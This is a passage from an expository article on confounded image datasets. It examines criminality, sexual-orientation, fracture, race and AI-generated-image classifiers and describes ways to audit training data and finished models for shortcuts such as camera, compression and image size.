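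The experiment shows that a difference in source is enough to produce an accuracy like Hashemi and Hall's, even with a much simpler method, and that testing on held-out pictures doesn't detect the problem. It doesn't show what Hashemi and Hall's network had learned, because Bowyer and colleagues trained a different classifier and took their "non-criminals" from a different collection. It also doesn't identify which difference between the sources the classifier used, because edge directions depend on pose, hairstyle, expression and the tightness of the crop as well as on the camera. The 63% accuracy on FERET is not far from chance, so it mainly shows that the 95.86% did not carry over.

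Bowyer and colleagues write that it is "infinitely more likely" that the network used only differences unrelated to the face. This judgement about plausibility is probably right, but rejecting the original claim doesn't depend on it. The claim fails because the experiment could not show whether the network had learned to recognize criminals' faces or rephotographed prints.

They also recall a dispute about programs that judge from two face pictures whether the people are related. In one popular test collection, both faces of each related pair had been cut from the same photo. Other researchers compared only the colours of the two pictures, without analysing the faces, and beat several published programs. A high score on that collection is therefore no evidence that a program recognises family resemblance, though again this doesn't show that the published programs used colour.

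People can make the same mistake. In one Cornell University study, volunteers did better than chance at telling criminals from other people, but the criminals' pictures were mugshots and the others were photos of students on campus. A later Cornell study used photos from a single source, and volunteers' accuracy was low but still above chance.

Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper in which the pictures for each label come from a different source. For anyone who still believes that faces reveal criminality, they suggest photographing identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or cropping two similar people from one group photo. Two people in a group photo share the camera, the exposure and the file, so a classifier can't use any of these to tell their labels apart.

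### Sexual orientation from dating photos

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a network could predict whether someone was gay or straight from a photo of their face. They used 35,326 photos from a US dating website. A face recognition network, VGG-Face, converted each photo into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier used these numbers to predict the sexual orientation stated in the person's profile.

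The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher "gay" score to a random photo of a gay person than to a random photo of a straight person. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means a perfect ranking. From a single photo, the model's AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for untrained people. With five photos of each man, the model's AUC rose to 0.91, but this does not mean it was right 91% of the time. The data scientist Jeremy Howard explains that if 7% of all the men were gay, only about half of the tenth with the highest scores would be gay.

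The photos of both groups came from the same website, so the main objection to Hashemi and Hall doesn't apply. The dispute is about the explanation. Wang and Kosinski argued that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the face. As evidence, they pointed to the outline of the face, which is hard to alter by grooming. The outline alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

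In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offer another explanation, which combines grooming with camera angle. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, that gay men and women wore glasses more often, and that young straight men were more likely to have beards. Guessing from eyeshadow alone identifies the lesbian in a pair of women 63% of the time, and adding six more yes/no questions about appearance and outdoor work raises this to 70%, close to the network's 71%. They give no such figure for men, whose photos the network classified more accurately.

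They attribute the differences in face outline to the angle of selfies. A camera held low makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead shorter, and they suspect that straight men tend to hold it low and straight women high. Wang and Kosinski had assumed that such temporary details don't affect VGG-Face's output. But Tom White tested the network and found that its output can be used to tell whether a face is smiling, with 92% accuracy, and whether it points to the right, with 100% accuracy on 576 pictures. The network therefore encodes pose and expression, but his test doesn't show whether the sexual orientation classifier used them. The survey doesn't show this either, because it covered other people and included none of the photos.

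Other critics accept that the network can make the prediction but reject the explanation for it. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017) points out that the network had trained on thousands of labelled photos and the human judges on none. Its higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that it used a cue people can't see, because it may be better at weighing visible cues such as baseball caps and glasses. Howard thinks the results support only a modest claim, that a network can sometimes tell photos of gay users of a dating site from photos of straight ones. He also considers it irresponsible to reply that "AI can't tell if you're gay", since a government could misuse such a model whatever cue it relies on.

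### Leuner's replication

In *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2018) repeated the experiment with 20,910 photos from three dating websites and added tests of the rival explanations. The table gives the AUC for a single photo.

| What the model received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face numbers | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positions of facial features | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| The face blurred to 5 by 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 |

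The prediction therefore worked again, this time better for women than for men. The evidence for the hormone explanation was weaker. The outline of the face had been among the best cues in the original study but was now among the worst, and the eyes were the best. This may be partly because Leuner's photos came from more countries and included more ethnic groups.

The most surprising result is that blurred pictures, in which each face was reduced to 25 coloured squares with no visible nose or jaw, predicted orientation as accurately as the positions of the facial features did. Something about brightness or colour must therefore be enough. It could be skin, make-up or lighting, and Leuner also mentions studio photography, editing, the type of phone and each website's compression. Compression is the least likely of these because it hardly changes the average colour of such large squares. A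 phone maker's colour processing would still affect the blurred picture.

To test the selfie explanation, Leuner used software to estimate head angles and calculated how each angle correlates with sexual orientation. For the up-and-down angle, the correlation was 0.03 for men and 0.10 for women. If the angles follow a bell curve, a rule based on that angle alone would have an AUC of about 0.52 for men and 0.56 for women, far below what the models achieved. The selfie explanation therefore does not fully explain the models' performance on these photos. However, Leuner had already discarded photos with the head tilted up or down by more than 10 degrees, so the effect may be larger in ordinary selfies.

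For men, the sideways tilt of the head had a correlation of 0.16 with sexual orientation, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59, so Leuner's conclusion that head pose and sexual orientation are not correlated is slightly too strong. The VGG-Face model could have used this tilt, but the model based on positions could not have used it directly, because tilting a head sideways doesn't change the distances between facial features.

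Beards and glasses are easier to judge because Leuner equalised them between the groups. In the collection, 57% of the straight men and 44% of the gay men had facial hair. When Leuner selected photos so that half the men in each group had facial hair and retrained the model, the AUC for men fell from 0.68 to 0.67. Equalising glasses also gave 0.67, so neither cue can explain much of the result for men. There were too few straight women with glasses to repeat the test for women, and make-up remains untested.

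Leuner also ran the models on the critics' own portraits, in which three people had changed their glasses, make-up or beard and the camera angle to look more stereotypically gay or straight. All three models gave both portraits of each person the same label. Leuner puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 512, but the calculation treats the models as independent coin flips. The similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes in each person's two portraits could also explain the matching labels, and six pictures are too few to support a strong conclusion.

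The source website is a possible confound. Every straight person's photo came from a general dating site, while more than 90% of the downloaded photos of gay people came from two sites for gay men or gay women only. If these shares survived the later selection, a model that recognised the website perfectly would have an AUC of about 0.95. The models scored much lower, so they can't have recognised it reliably, but even a weak trace of the website would have helped them. The original study used a single website, so it is less exposed to this confound.

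### Photographs under the same conditions

Kosinski later used laboratory photos to study a different trait, political orientation. *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023) describes photos of 591 people, standardised for head position, expression, grooming and image properties. A face recognition program's predictions correlated at 0.22 with the participants' political views after adjustment for age, gender and ethnicity. Predictions by people who looked at the same photos correlated at 0.21.

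A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation, so the prediction is weak. But all the participants faced the same camera and had no say in the angle, so their choice of camera or angle can't explain the result. A model derived from these photos also predicted the political orientation of 3,401 politicians from ordinary pictures, with a correlation of about 0.13.

This shows what sort of photos could settle the dispute about sexual orientation, but it doesn't settle it, because political views are a different trait and may show in the face differently. There is already some evidence for human judges. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several studies in which people guessed sexual orientation no better than chance once pose, lighting, glasses and make-up were controlled.

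### Hip fractures and the X-ray machine

Hospitals record which machine took each X-ray, who ordered it and how urgently, so researchers can measure confounds that they could only guess at in images collected from the web. According to the review *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, models meant to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia had learned to recognise the institution that an X-ray came from.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital group, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained models on the same image features to predict fracture and 19 other variables. The AUC was 0.78 for fracture, 1.00 for telling apart the two most common scanner models, and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

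These figures show that the features encode the scanner. Details in the hospital's records, such as the scanner, department and priority, were also a possible confound, because they predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image. Adding the image did not improve the AUC.

To find out whether the fracture model relied on such facts, the researchers changed which X-rays were in the test set without altering the images. They kept all 207 test X-rays with a fracture and matched each one to the most similar X-ray without a fracture, first by the patient's age and sex, and then by longer lists of facts. For an 80-year-old woman who had fallen and was X-rayed on a certain scanner, they would look for a fracture-free X-ray that fit that description as closely as possible. After this matching, the model can still use a visible fracture to tell the two groups apart, but the matched facts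 no longer help.

| How the researchers chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| By age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also by body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also by scanner, department, priority and other hospital facts | 0.52 |

In the last row, the model does no better than guessing. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had been predicting fractures indirectly, through the patient and the hospital. This is strong evidence that the model relied on the matched variables as a group, but it doesn't isolate the scanner's effect, because the last step equalised many variables at once. The step before it doesn't isolate the effect of patient characteristics either, because matching on pain and falls happened to even out the fracture rates on the two most common scanners.

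The model's design probably made the problem worse. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 pixels and then reduced its features to the ten numbers that captured most of the variation between pictures. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A thin fracture line contributes little to the overall variation, so much of the evidence for it may have been lost before the classifier was trained.

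They repeated the test on another team's hip fracture model, from Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and fully matched X-rays. That model first located the hip joint, cropped the X-ray to it and kept 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It also had twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures and more carefully checked labels. The test was less strict because there were fewer variables to match by, but a model that depended heavily on any of them should have lost some accuracy. A network trained on hospital data with many possible confounds may therefore still learn to recognize the fracture itself.

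Race is a harder case because nobody knows what feature of an X-ray would show it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports networks that predict patients' race from X-rays with high accuracy. Body mass index, one possible explanation, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 on its own, and the networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with a similar index. For breast X-rays, tissue density and age together gave an AUC of 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images.

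The comparison within groups is the more convincing of these because it holds the suspected confound constant, but it can rule out only the confounds that researchers test. The X-ray machine's settings are another possible confound, since patients of different races may go to different hospitals or departments. To test the settings in the same way, researchers would need to know them for every image and have enough patients of each race imaged with similar ones.

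### Detectors that recognised JPEG files

A detector of generated images must tell photographs from pictures made by programs such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. Researchers usually take the photographs from existing collections, which store them as JPEGs, and save the generated pictures as PNGs, without JPEG compression. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found some version of this mismatch in all six collections they reviewed, then tested whether detectors used it.

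The researchers trained a separate ResNet50 detector for each of the eight image generators in GenImage, a large collection of pictures. The detectors were almost perfect on pictures from the generator they were trained on. When the researchers compressed the generated test pictures, even lightly, the detectors classified them as real photographs. At a JPEG quality of 95, where 100 is the best, average accuracy across the generators was 54%, barely better than guessing.

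That result has two explanations. The detectors may have used compression as a sign of a real photo, or the compression may have destroyed the faint marks they used to identify a generator. To test which explanation was right, Grommelt and colleagues used real photos of faces stored without compression. A real photo contains no generator marks, so compressing it can't destroy any. The table shows how often the detector trained on Midjourney pictures correctly classified these photos as real.

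| Uncompressed | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.5% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 99.95% | 100% |

The more heavily the researchers compressed the same photos, the more often the detector classified them as real, so compression itself almost certainly influenced its output. If compression had been its only cue, the detector should have classified nearly all the uncompressed photos as generated, but it did so for only a fifth of them (first column).

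The researchers then removed the difference by keeping only photographs with a quality of 96 and compressing the generated pictures to the same level. After retraining, average accuracy on test pictures compressed to 95 rose from 54% to 67%. At a quality of 60 it was still only 55%, so heavy compression probably also destroys some of the marks a generator leaves.

Size was a second confound in GenImage, because each generator produces pictures of one fixed size, while photographs come in many sizes. A detector trained on BigGAN, whose pictures are 128 pixels wide, classified most photographs correctly but did worse on very small ones. Resizing every picture to 224 pixels doesn't hide the original size differences, because a large picture loses more detail than a small one.

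When Grommelt and colleagues evened out both size and compression, ResNet50's average accuracy across all generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000. A second type of network improved by a similar amount. The researchers had also balanced what the pictures show, so the 11-point gain can't be attributed to size and compression alone. But accuracy fell somewhat on pictures from generators with the same output size as the one used in training. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, for example, lost about 7 points on pictures from Wukong, presumably because some of their earlier success had come from the shared size. This drop supports the researchers' account.

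A common remedy is to compress training pictures at random. Grommelt and colleagues think this helps but leaves part of the confound, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the generated pictures only once. They also warn of differences they did not remove. For example, Stable Diffusion was trained on one collection of web pictures, while the photographs in GenImage come from another, and a detector could learn to tell the two styles apart.

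Later work has changed how researchers test detectors. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs. Its own method learns what real images look like and does not depend on the difference in format, but the behaviour of some leading detectors was less clear. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a test set of only uncompressed images, both real and generated. It also uses a version of GenImage with 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images of about the same JPEG quality. To match subject matter as well, it includes tests with images generated from descriptions of real ones.

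### What settled a case

The JPEG case is the clearest because two independent kinds of evidence agree. Changing the compression of a picture changed the detector's answer, and training without the difference produced a detector that coped better with compression. Other kinds of evidence settle less:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A property matches the label in the collection | The accuracy doesn't prove that the model recognises the object | Whether the model used the property |
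| A rule based on the property alone scores as well as the model | The property is sufficient for that score | Whether the model used it |
| The answer changes when only the property changes | The model uses the property | How much of its accuracy depends on it |
| Accuracy falls to chance on matched test pictures | The model relied on the matched properties as a group | Which of them mattered most |
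| Accuracy stays the same after equalising the property | The model doesn't need that property | Every property that nobody equalised |

By this standard, the confounded network in the shampoo bottle study belongs in the same category as the JPEG detectors, since its predictions followed the phone when the maker varied. The New York fracture model is proven to have relied on a group of confounds that includes the scanner. For the dating photos, beards and glasses are largely ruled out for men, while lighting, make-up and the phone remain possible.

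In Hashemi and Hall's set of 10,000 pictures, all the "criminals" came from the rephotographed prints and none of the others did. The set therefore had no discordant picture on which to test their network, so the network can't move beyond the first row with those pictures.

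## Audits of the training data

Bowyer and colleagues found the flaws in the criminality study by reading how others had assembled the image collections it used. Someone who has the images can also measure how closely each recorded property correlates with the label, and test whether the label can be predicted from pictures without the object. These checks examine only the data, so they can reveal a possible confound but can't show whether a model relies on it.

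### Class against everything on record

An audit starts by counting the images. Hashemi and Hall reported 8,401 mugshots from a NIST collection whose web page lists only 3,248, and Bowyer and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy. An audit also checks for copies. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) examined public collections of brain scans used to train tumour detectors. In the most popular one, 28.8% of the test images had a near-identical copy among the training images. Removing these copies changed the accuracy of nine kinds of network by less than a point on average, so a stable score doesn't prove that a collection is sound.

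The auditor then makes one table for each recorded property: camera, lens, focal length, file format, image size, source and photographer. Each table has a row for every class, and Cramér's V measures how strongly the property is associated with class. Empty cells matter because without discordant photos, which break the usual pairing of class and camera, no later test can tell the two apart.

An audit that compares focal lengths between classes should first convert them to their full-frame equivalents. A phone's main lens has a focal length of only a few millimetres but frames a scene about as widely as a 25 mm lens on a full-frame camera, so the raw figures mostly separate phones from larger cameras. The converted figures show whether photographers framed one class more tightly than another.

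Cramér's V is misleadingly high when a property has many values. If 200 photographers took the 2,000 bird photos and had no preference for either species, V would be about √(199/2,000), or 0.32, by chance. The auditor can find this baseline for any table by shuffling the labels a few hundred times and recalculating V each time.

Separate tables can also hide a link. Suppose one birdwatching club photographs herons with Canon cameras and pigeons with Nikons, while an equally active club does the reverse. The camera table would have a V of 0, although camera and club together determine the species. Badgeley and colleagues found a milder case in their hip X-rays. Of 19 facts about the patient and the hospital, 15 correlated with fracture overall, and the other four correlated with it only on particular scanners. Some of those four correlations may be due to chance, because testing each scanner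 separately makes false positives more likely.

### Predicting the label from metadata alone

A classifier given only the metadata can combine all these properties. For the herons, it would be right 95% of the time from the lens alone, so an image classifier's score of 96% is very little evidence that it recognises birds. If the metadata classifier were right only 55% of the time, the recorded properties could not account for the 96%, though an unrecorded one still could.

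Vangala and colleagues trained such a classifier on the brain scans, giving it each file's pixel dimensions, file size, colour mode and JPEG settings, but not the picture. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on scans with and without a tumour, was 95.9%, about the same as ResNet networks that received the pictures. The collection combines three older ones with different mixes of diagnoses, so anything that identifies which of the three a scan came from helps predict the diagnosis.

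The ResNets never received the file size or JPEG settings. They could use only traces of the source that remained in the pixels after resizing, and the matching scores don't show that they did. The contents of the scan can also affect file size, because a JPEG file is larger when the picture contains more detail, although Vangala and colleagues describe features such as file size as free of anatomy.

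Metadata can also be legitimate evidence of what a photo shows. Boutell and Luo (2004), in *Bayesian Fusion of Camera Metadata Cues in Semantic Scene Classification*, used it to tell indoor from outdoor photos. The flash had fired in 90% of the indoor photos and 19% of the outdoor ones, and exposures were longer indoors. A classifier using these two cues labelled 92.2% of 2,049 test photos correctly, compared with 81.0% for one that used colour and texture. All the photos came from one camera model, so differences between cameras can't explain the result. The metadata predicted the label mainly because rooms are darker than streets.

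A property can mislead a network only if it is linked to the label and the network can detect it in the pixels. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both the property's link with the label (utility) and how well a network can infer it from the picture (detectability). The table shows the results for a well-known collection of skin lesion pictures, labelled malignant or benign.

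| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Age has a fairly strong link with malignancy but is hard to infer from a close-up of skin. Image height and width are more worrying because they can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. A network could still infer them after the researchers had resized and cropped every picture to the same dimensions. Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage using an artificial property with a similarly strong link to malignancy. In the worst case, a model that relied on this property would lose about 0.2 of its AUC.

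### When the metadata is missing

Most image collections no longer have the camera metadata that these checks need. In 2004 Boutell and Luo obtained figures from a large online photo service, where 71% of pictures still had this metadata. Stojnić and colleagues found it in only about 2% of the pictures in LAION.

An auditor should list "missing" as its own category in the table instead of dropping images without metadata. Suppose the heron photos came from a photo-sharing site that keeps metadata and the pigeon photos from a messaging app that removes it. Missing metadata then identifies the pigeon photos, and a network can identify them from the traces of the app's compression. Drenkow and colleagues left out lesion pictures with missing values, which could hide such a link. In their analysis of intensive care records, though, many of the most detectable potential shortcuts were missing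 values.

An auditor may be able to estimate the lost settings from the pixels. *EXIF as Language* (2023) describes two networks that produce lists of numbers, one from patches of photos and the other from camera metadata. They are trained to produce similar lists for a patch and its own metadata, and different lists for mismatched pairs. This avoids the error-prone task of predicting each setting directly. An auditor could compare a photo's patches with metadata for several candidate cameras, such as a phone and a camera with a 400 mm lens, and choose the closest match. The method uses full-resolution patches because shrinking a photo can remove the fine detail it needs, so it suits original files better than the small copies in many datasets.

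Errors in such estimates can make a link look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose a tool identifies the lens type correctly 70% of the time for both species. It would assign 68% of the herons (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3) and 32% of the pigeons to a zoom lens, so V would appear to be 0.36 instead of 0.9. Now suppose that lens and species are unrelated, but the tool has learned to associate herons with zoom lenses. If it assigns 70% of the herons and 30% of the pigeons to a zoom lens, V will appear to be 0.4 instead of 0.

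An auditor can't tell from the table alone whether a link between bird and lens is real or an error of the tool that estimated the lens. Such an error could happen, since the probes that Ramos and colleagues trained to predict camera settings were more accurate when the scene was visible. An auditor can cover the birds before estimating the lens, or check the tool on photos of herons and pigeons taken with a known lens.

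### Pictures without the object

An auditor can also check for confounds without metadata by removing the object from every picture, training a new classifier on what is left, and testing it on held-out pictures treated the same way. If the classifier's accuracy is well above chance, something other than the object predicts the label.

*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* reviews experiments that kept only a 20-by-20-pixel piece of blank background from each picture. In Yale Faces B, a collection of portraits, a network trained on these pieces identified the person correctly 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% for guessing. In Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy pictures, the figures were 30.8% and 12.5%.

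Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, used even less of each picture. PlantVillage contains 54,305 pictures of single leaves on a grey or black background, in 38 classes of plant and disease. Noyan kept eight pixels from each picture, at the four corners and the middle of each side. A classifier trained on these pixels was right 49.0% of the time. The same procedure on handwritten digits with a uniform background gave 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so the procedure doesn't create the high accuracy.

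Listing the cameras used for each class would not have revealed this confound, because the photographers used one camera for all the leaf pictures. They worked outdoors in both sun and cloud, so the light or the backing may have differed from class to class.

Noyan's baseline of 2.6% is too low, though. It assumes that all 38 classes are equally large, but the largest class in PlantVillage contains about a tenth of the pictures, so always naming that class would be right about 10% of the time. The classifier given only eight pixels still does far better than that. Noyan's evidence that the confound remains after the background is cut out is much weaker. It comes from classifiers given only a measure of blur, which were right 11.7% of the time for whole pictures and 10.0% for the leaves alone, close to the 10% baseline. The conclusion is still plausible, since light and blur affect the leaf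 too.

Unequal class sizes also complicate a larger study. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network on whole pictures from eight plant collections, then tested them on small patches from the corners and centre. The table gives average accuracy for five of the collections.

| Collection | Guessing | Whole pictures | Patches | Patches, with equal classes in the test |
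|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 50% | 92.2% | 91.1% | Two networks at chance, two above |
| DeepWeeds | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | Near chance |
| OpenSprayer | 50% | 93.4% | 70.2% | All four above chance |
| Cassava | 20% | 71.3% | 33.6% | Mixed, with one network clearly above |
| PlantVillage | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% | Not tested |

For DeepWeeds, the networks probably assigned nearly every patch to the same class, which is often correct when that class is large. Only OpenSprayer gives consistent evidence of a background cue.

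A low score in this study doesn't show that a collection is free of confounds either. The networks had trained on whole pictures, so an enlarged patch of 20 by 20 pixels was unlike their training images, and they could misclassify it even if it contained a usable trace. For PlantVillage, Dalal and colleagues found 12.9% accuracy with 15 classes, while Noyan, who trained a model on background pixels, found 49.0% with 38 classes. Auditors should therefore train a network on the reduced pictures.

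High accuracy on the corners of outdoor photos is hard to interpret. A classifier that tells herons from pigeons this way may be using blur, but it may also be using reeds and paving stones, which are fair evidence for some purposes. Using patches of plain sky or water reduces these habitat cues. For photos with no blank area, *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* proposes applying smoothing filters or wave-pattern transforms to the whole picture. These affect visible content and hidden background cues differently, so the change in accuracy can point to a confound.

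Covering the object can create a new cue. For this reason, *Noise or Signal* (2020) criticises an earlier test set that hid objects behind large black rectangles. A standing heron would leave a tall, narrow rectangle and a pigeon a squarer one. Covering the same central area in every photo avoids this problem, as long as no bill or tail sticks out.

### Name that dataset

If the photos for each class come from a different source, a network can do well by recognising the source. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested how easy that is by training a simple classifier to name the dataset a picture came from. With 1,000 training pictures from each of 12 popular datasets, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. With pictures from five datasets, cropped to show only cars, it was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Some differences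 were visible, such as many side views in one dataset and racing cars in another.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger and supposedly more varied collections. They trained a network on a million pictures from each of three web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the correct source 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty people who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC alone, and a network trained to tell these apart did no better than chance on new pictures.

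They doubted that compression or similar traces were the main cause, because accuracy remained high when they disturbed such traces in every picture, at 78.1% with strong blur and 68.4% with pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, found further support for content as the cause. A program described each picture in a sentence, and a classifier given only these sentences was right 63.8% of the time. The datasets differ in what they show. For example, YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

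*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Pictures in the three collections tend to have different original sizes, and resizing them all to 224 pixels leaves different traces. When the researchers gave three trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels wide, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% to DataComp. When the researchers shrank all the real pictures to 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Networks trained only on the detail lost in resizing reached 88–89%, but this result is harder to interpret because that detail can include the outlines of objects.

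Saleknia and Sabokrou also used the self-supervised encoder DINOv2 to sort the pictures into three groups by content, without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the collections differ little in content. That conclusion is too strong, because the groups might correspond to people, landscapes and products, which all three collections could contain in different proportions. A simple classifier trained to identify the dataset from the same encoder's output was right 67% of the time.

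Both explanations are probably partly right. The textures are strong evidence that the networks responded to original size, while the sentences show that content alone can identify the source fairly often. An auditor whose network can identify a photo's source still has to find out which difference between the sources it uses. The result is a warning about the labels only if source and class are correlated.

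### Balancing the collection

Noyan recommends dealing with confounds before taking any pictures, by listing the conditions that could vary and either controlling or randomising each one. Jackson and colleagues did this with their shampoo bottles by having four people photograph both makers' products with five phones.

In the bird example, every photographer would have to photograph both species with every camera. Four photographers, five cameras and two species make 40 combinations, which requires 1,000 photos at 25 per combination. With fifty species instead of two, and with two distances and two habitats added, there are 4,000 combinations and 100,000 photos. Photos from the web would rarely fit such a plan.

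Randomising the lens takes less work than filling every combination of lens and label. If a coin toss decides between phone and zoom lens for each bird, the association between lens and label in a collection of 2,000 photos, measured by Cramér's V, will be only about 0.02 by chance.

But the herons will still keep their distance, and from 8 m a typical phone camera shows a bird about an eighth as wide as a 200 mm lens does. A heron that is 112 pixels wide in the shrunken zoom photo is about 14 pixels wide in the phone photo. If the photographers then walk up to the pigeons, the size of the bird becomes a new confound. To avoid this, they would have to photograph the pigeons from 8 m too and accept tiny birds in half the pictures.

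Balancing an existing collection means discarding photos. The small cells of the heron table contain 50 photos each, so an even selection keeps only 200 of the 2,000. Adding photos can help, but it can also make the confound worse. Noyan describes an extension of PlantVillage to 58 classes, of which 18 had only field pictures and 28 only laboratory pictures, so a network could rule out many classes just by recognising the setting.

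In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and providers must address how they collected it and where it came from. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

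## Audits of a finished model

Anyone who can submit photos to a classifier can test whether it uses the link between lens and species, even without the training photos. They can submit photos taken with different lenses and compare the answers. The evidence is stronger when the photos differ in fewer other ways.

### The same bird through two lenses

The best test is to photograph the same bird with both kinds of equipment. An auditor could mount a phone next to a camera with a 200 mm lens, trigger both at once, so that the bird, its pose, the reeds and the light are the same, and submit the two photos. If the classifier answers "heron" for the zoom photo and "pigeon" for the phone photo, either the equipment made the difference or the scores for the two labels are so close that any small change would flip the answer. To measure how unstable the answers are, the auditor would also take pairs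 of photos in quick succession with the same camera and count how often the answer changes within a pair.

At 8 m, the bird is much smaller in the phone photo, so the auditor crops that photo until the bird fills the same share of the frame as in the other camera's photo. The heron is still about 250 pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel phone photo, which is enough for a 224-pixel network input. Both cameras stood in the same place, so the perspective is identical and the test covers blur, noise, colour and sharpening. The auditor could instead walk up to the bird with the phone, though a live heron may not stay still and a stuffed one may be needed. This approach may be closer to how people use the app, but it also changes the perspective and background, which makes the cause harder to identify.

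Only pairs with different answers help distinguish a lens effect from chance. If the lens has no effect, a change from "heron" to "pigeon" is as likely as the reverse, so six changes would all go the same way only 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Six changes in the same direction therefore meet the usual 5% standard. If no answer changes in 60 pairs, the true rate of change is probably below 5%, because at a 5% rate all 60 would stay unchanged less than one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰).

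Ramos and colleagues used the same design for PairCams, but they measured the similarity between an encoder's outputs for the photos, whereas an audit of a bird app records the app's final answer. A consistent change in that answer shows that the equipment affects it, at least for birds like those in the test, but doesn't show which trace of the equipment is responsible.

### Changing one trace in steps

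An auditor can isolate a trace by editing it into existing photos. To test background blur, the auditor starts with phone photos of pigeons and of herons, separates each bird from its surroundings, and blurs the surroundings with discs 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, measured at the network's input resolution. These widths roughly cover the range of blur between a phone and a 200 mm lens in open country.

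The test needs both species because any damage to a picture can lower accuracy. If blur only makes birds harder to recognise, the classifier will make more mistakes on both. If the classifier is using blur as a shortcut, it will label more pigeons as herons as the background blur increases, and it will correctly label herons it had mistaken for pigeons. Increasing the blur in steps also shows whether the effect begins within the range that real lenses produce, since a classifier that fails only under more extreme blur has a different problem.

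Auditors can test for compression in the same way, and Grommelt and colleagues' test of uncompressed face photos is a good example to follow. If it is unclear which class the trace of sharpening should favour, the auditor should test photos of both classes and look for a change towards the same answer in each.

Editing a photo also changes things the auditor did not mean to change. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it also removes sensor noise, and a classifier might be responding to the missing noise. Cutting out the bird can leave a faint outline around it. Saving the edited photo as a JPEG compresses it a second time. An auditor can deal with some of this by adding noise back after blurring and by putting every comparison photo through the same steps without the intended change, which means cutting out the bird, pasting it back and saving the photo at the same quality.

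Generative editors, which redraw part of a picture from a written instruction, have side effects that are harder to predict. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), which tests suspected shortcuts by editing images, therefore compares each edit with a "null" edit made by the same editor. If the edit changes one region, the null edit redraws that region from a description of what is already there. If the edit changes the whole picture, the null edit slightly brightens or blurs it.

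A null edit is a sensible control for weather or lighting, but it would be a bad one for lenses. The null edit slightly blurs the picture, so if a classifier relies on blur, its answers will change there too, and the comparison will hide part of the effect. Automatic checks on the edits can also go wrong. *Peel, Don't Whack* considered using CLIP to check that the object was still recognisable after an edit, but it would have flagged 2% to 14% of the unedited pictures.

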